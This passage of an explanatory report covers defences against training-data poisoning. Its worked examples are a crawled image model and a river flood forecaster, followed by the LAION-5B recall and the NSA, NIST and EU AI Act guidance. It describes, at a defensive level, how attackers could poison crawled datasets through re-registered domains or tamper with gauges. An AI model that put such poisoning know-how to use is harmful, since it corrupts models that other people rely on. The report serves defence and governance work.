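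This order of steps differs slightly from the official advice of the NSA and its partners, who want organisations to verify a dataset before ingestion, sign it at ingestion and not store suspicious data. But a developer can rarely examine a picture without copying it first, so most of the checking has to happen in quarantine. Deleting everything suspicious would also destroy evidence of an attack. A sensible compromise is to delete the rejected file but keep its hash, its source and the reason for rejecting it, so that the developer will recognise the same file if it turns up on another website.

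Grades are useful only if they stay with the data. An average of readings from ten rain gauges should carry the grade of the least trusted gauge, unless the operator has shown that one bad gauge cannot move the average far. A developer might allow data with middling grades in pretraining but use only the best-graded data in post-training, where one contributor's examples can make up much of the dataset.

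### The image model

The table applies the procedure to a developer who downloads pictures from a public list of addresses.

| Step | What the developer does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Saves the address, caption, download time and the date on which the domain was registered | A domain sold before it lapsed keeps its old registration date |
| Quarantine | Holds the pictures for a month on isolated machines, because a malformed file can attack the program that opens it | A patient attacker loses nothing by waiting |
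| Check | Compares hashes and runs filters | Some pictures were misleading before the maintainer hashed them |
| Grade | Puts exact matches from long-established sites at the top and changed pictures from re-registered domains at the bottom | An attacker can run a respectable website for years |
| Sign and freeze | Has a second employee approve the batch | The signature also covers any poison that passed the checks |
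| Restrict changes | Lets only approved training jobs read the version | Two employees could collude |
| Log use | Links each model to its data | Outsiders who adapt the model may keep no records |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier model | The earlier model may contain the same poison |

Suppose the list has 10 million entries and has aged as badly as CC-3M had by 2023. About 8.8 million pictures are still online, but only 3.3 million match their original hashes. If the developer needs five million, it could make up the difference with 1.7 million changed pictures that still look like the originals and come from domains nobody has re-registered. This excludes most people who bought lapsed domains, but about a third of the training set now has weaker evidence behind it, and the grades show which pictures those are.

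Three months later, an outside researcher reports that one website supplied poisoned pictures. The records show 900 pictures from that site in the fourth version of the dataset, and two models that used that version. The developer can return customers to an earlier model the same day, if that model didn't use pictures from the site. Retraining without the 900 pictures might take weeks. Without the records, the developer would have to suspect every model it had.

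### The flood forecaster

The forecaster can't quarantine river readings for a month before using them in a live forecast. If each gauge reports every 15 minutes, the forecaster can hold a reading for perhaps two minutes. Readings therefore need two routes, a fast one into the live forecast and a slow one into the training archive.

On the fast route, a gateway first confirms which station sent the reading and records the time, station number and unit of measurement. NSA and its partners recommend checking such descriptive data for completeness and consistency before training. A change from feet to metres is far easier to catch here than in an archive. Even so, a partner's feed may not identify the station that produced a reading. Software then compares the reading with the valid range, the previous reading and nearby gauges, and grades it as confirmed, unconfirmed or rejected, so a false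 reading that passes these comparisons will be graded as confirmed.

A second employee cannot approve each reading in two minutes, so approval has to apply to the checking rules instead. One engineer sets the thresholds and another approves them, which is close to what Clark and Wilson intended. A mistake in an approved rule will affect every reading, so the forecaster should log which version of the rules was used to grade each one. The system signs the graded reading and passes it to the model. If the reading was false and the forecast missed a flood, a rollback cannot undo the damage.

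On the slow route, readings might wait three months before anyone can train on them. During that time, staff can visit the gauges, compare the recorded level with a painted board in the river and downgrade readings from any gauge that somebody has tampered with. Corrections go in as new entries beside the original readings. The wait doesn't help if nobody visits the gauges. The Colorado farmers' tampering lasted about 11 months, so without visits, records from the first eight would have left quarantine before the tampering ended.

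After the wait, the forecaster freezes a version of the archive, logs which models learn from it and keeps the old ones. It could also keep a spare model trained without the most important upstream gauge. If somebody suspects tampering with that gauge, the forecaster can switch models within minutes and accept a less accurate forecast. Tampering with the other gauges could still affect the spare model.

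### Using a source less, or not at all

Some sources may not be worth using. To decide, an operator can compare how well the system performs without the source against the harm that a false item from it could do. A forecaster can drop an unattended gauge that adds only a few minutes of warning, but one that gives a town two extra hours is much harder to give up.

The forecaster could keep that gauge and let it raise warnings but never cancel them. An attacker who made it read low could then block the gauge's own warning, but not one that other evidence supported. An attacker who made it read high could still cause a false alarm, and after several, people might stop evacuating. An organisation can also restrict what the model's output controls. The National Academies committee describes a watchdog that compares an AI system's output with fixed limits and takes control if the output crosses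 them. A watchdog on a dam could prevent the gates from opening faster than engineers consider safe, whatever the forecast.

Restricting an image model to low-stakes uses is less reliable. A developer may train a model on crawled pictures to sort holiday photographs, and another team may later adapt it to recognise road signs. The model therefore has to come with the grade of its training data and a warning about the uses that the developer ruled out.

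Retraining less often gives an organisation more time to check new data and gives an attacker fewer snapshots to target. It doesn't reduce the amount of poisoned data if the organisation trains on the same year's data in one batch instead of 12. The model also becomes less accurate as the world changes. A river-forecasting model may need retraining quickly if builders are straightening the river, while a model that recognises common animals can probably wait.

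### The recall of LAION-5B

The best publicly documented recall of a large dataset involved illegal images, not poisoning. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION said the same day that its datasets hold only links to public web content, not images (LAION (2023)). It also took the dataset offline. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared more than eight months later, on 30 August 2024.

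LAION (2024) explains how the cleaning worked. Two child protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known images and addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with the hashes of its own entries and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It could do this because it had hashed the pictures in early 2023 as a defence against replaced pictures, after Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison such lists.

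People can also use the new list to clean old copies of LAION-5B by deleting every entry that the new list lacks. The less strict of LAION's two new versions leaves out about 65 million entries, only about 1.1% of the dataset. Nearly all of them were removed because an automated filter rated the picture as very likely unsafe and the text contained suspicious keywords. The removed entries outnumber the links that matched by roughly 29,000 to one, so comparing the lists doesn't give anyone a directory of illegal pictures.

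LAION could only urge laboratories to replace their old copies. It had published the original list openly, so it had no complete record of who had downloaded it. The dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face now requires users to share their contact information (LAION), which would make it easier to warn them next time.

Recalling a list doesn't change the models already trained on it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Stanford recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". It adds that Runway, which had worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The recall also didn't remove the linked pictures from the web, because LAION didn't control the websites.

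Poisoned data would be harder to identify for a recall. Child protection organisations had spent years cataloguing the pictures that LAION needed to find, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of poisoned pictures, so a maintainer would first have to work out which entries to remove. LAION also says it learned of Stanford's findings from journalists only one day before publication, and it wants researchers to warn maintainers earlier. Researchers are more likely to do so if a dataset maintainer publishes a contact address for security reports and answers it.

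### What official guidance and law require

The guidance that NSA and its US, British, Australian and New Zealand partners issued in May 2025 covers outside data most directly, and much of the entry procedure follows its advice on verification, signatures and append-only storage. The guidance is non-binding and aimed mainly at organisations that use AI in their work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises against using crawled data without the resources to vet it, which is reasonable for a water company choosing data for its own small model. But the same advice would keep many university groups from using crawled data, while large companies could continue by declaring their own vetting adequate.

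The National Academies committee concentrates on the protected side. It recommends four stages of network security for the US Air Force:

- Map every AI component and the data it relies on, and write access rules from the map.
- Divide the network into segments, so that corruption in one does not spread to others.
- Monitor the traffic between segments, and adjust routes and capacity as conditions change.
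- Grant access to stored data through continuous authentication, without relying on network addresses or reusable tokens.

For the flood forecaster, this would leave only a narrow connection between the live system and the training archive. The joint guidance recommends updating models regularly with current data, while the committee warns that an adversary may have influenced data from operations. Waiting before adding new data to the archive is a way to follow both, though it would make the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

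NIST's work is mostly unfinished. Its current classification of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025, and NIST describes its guidance as voluntary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on AI agents, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. The announcement uses "SI" ("Super Intelligence") because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Searches for the old term may miss the new documents.

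NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* could have more practical force. The project is meant to adapt the US government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI, including training and test data. US agencies already have to choose their controls from that catalogue, so auditors could ask about specific measures. By late October 2026, however, the project had produced only a concept paper and an annotated outline of one part. NIST also collected comments until January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile. Under that profile, organisations would include data poisoning in their risk assessments, according to the National Law Review.

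The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. Article 10 requires their developers to manage the origin of training data and to make it as free of errors as possible. These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

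The phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. Technical standards were supposed to make it more specific, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the drafters had missed two deadlines for the full set. A developer therefore can't yet look up how many pictures to inspect or how long to quarantine them.

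The Act may not cover either example. A general image model is not high-risk merely because it is large, and a forecasting model that only informs the public may not be either, though one that helps run a dam for a water supply might be. Separately, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Customers can learn from this summary that a model was trained on a web crawl, but not whether anyone had poisoned the pages.

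### Who bears the duty?

NSA and its partners assign duties to everyone in the data supply chain. Curators, who compile datasets, should hash and certify them. Developers of foundation models, which others adapt for their own purposes, should make every effort to filter out malicious data. Users should review the developers' security claims before accepting a model. If each group relies on the others to check the data, a poisoned image can pass through unchecked.

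Some duties belong to the curator because nobody else can perform them, such as hashing each picture when it joins the list. It is much harder to make the curator responsible for the content. LAION, a non-profit with limited resources, disclaims responsibility for what its links lead to and strongly advises against using its datasets in industry. Companies have used them anyway. PetaPixel reports that Google confirmed using LAION data for its first Imagen image generator.

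If the law made curators liable for every linked picture, many would probably stop publishing. Large companies would keep crawling the web privately, and outsiders could no longer inspect the results. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can examine them. Thiel's discovery supports this, though it came more than a year after the dataset's release.

The model developer should bear the main duty, because it chose the data, has the training logs and can retrain. The AI Act broadly takes this approach for high-risk systems. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the developer the information it needs, but the Act exempts most components published under free and open-source licences. That exemption probably covers many free datasets, so the developer cannot pass the work back to their curators.

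Users are responsible for how much they rely on the model. The Act also requires operators of high-risk systems to ensure that their input data is relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control that data. For a forecaster that reads other agencies' gauges, this exception could cover most of the input, so its contracts with those agencies may matter more than the Act.

Suppliers can realistically certify their data if they keep the claim modest. NSA and its partners want an assurance that a product contains no *known* compromised data. They also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material at all when they publish it. A curator of five billion links could honestly certify this only by relying heavily on the qualifier "to the best of their ability".

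Even an assurance that a dataset contains no known illegal material depends on whose knowledge counts. Before December 2023, LAION could truthfully have said it knew of no illegal links in its list, although child protection organisations already had hashes of many of the pictures. A certificate should therefore state which lists and tests the supplier used, and when. Re-LAION-5B comes close to this. LAION states that it checked the links against the two organisations' lists as of July 2024, so a buyer can see that the check does not cover anything discovered since.

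An agency with 200 river gauges could certify more, including when staff last inspected and calibrated each gauge. It could also promise to report suspected tampering within a day and to identify the affected readings afterwards. The forecaster could write these promises into the contract and visit a few gauges to check the agency's claims. But a small company that subscribes to a large developer's model has little bargaining power and will usually have to accept the standard terms.
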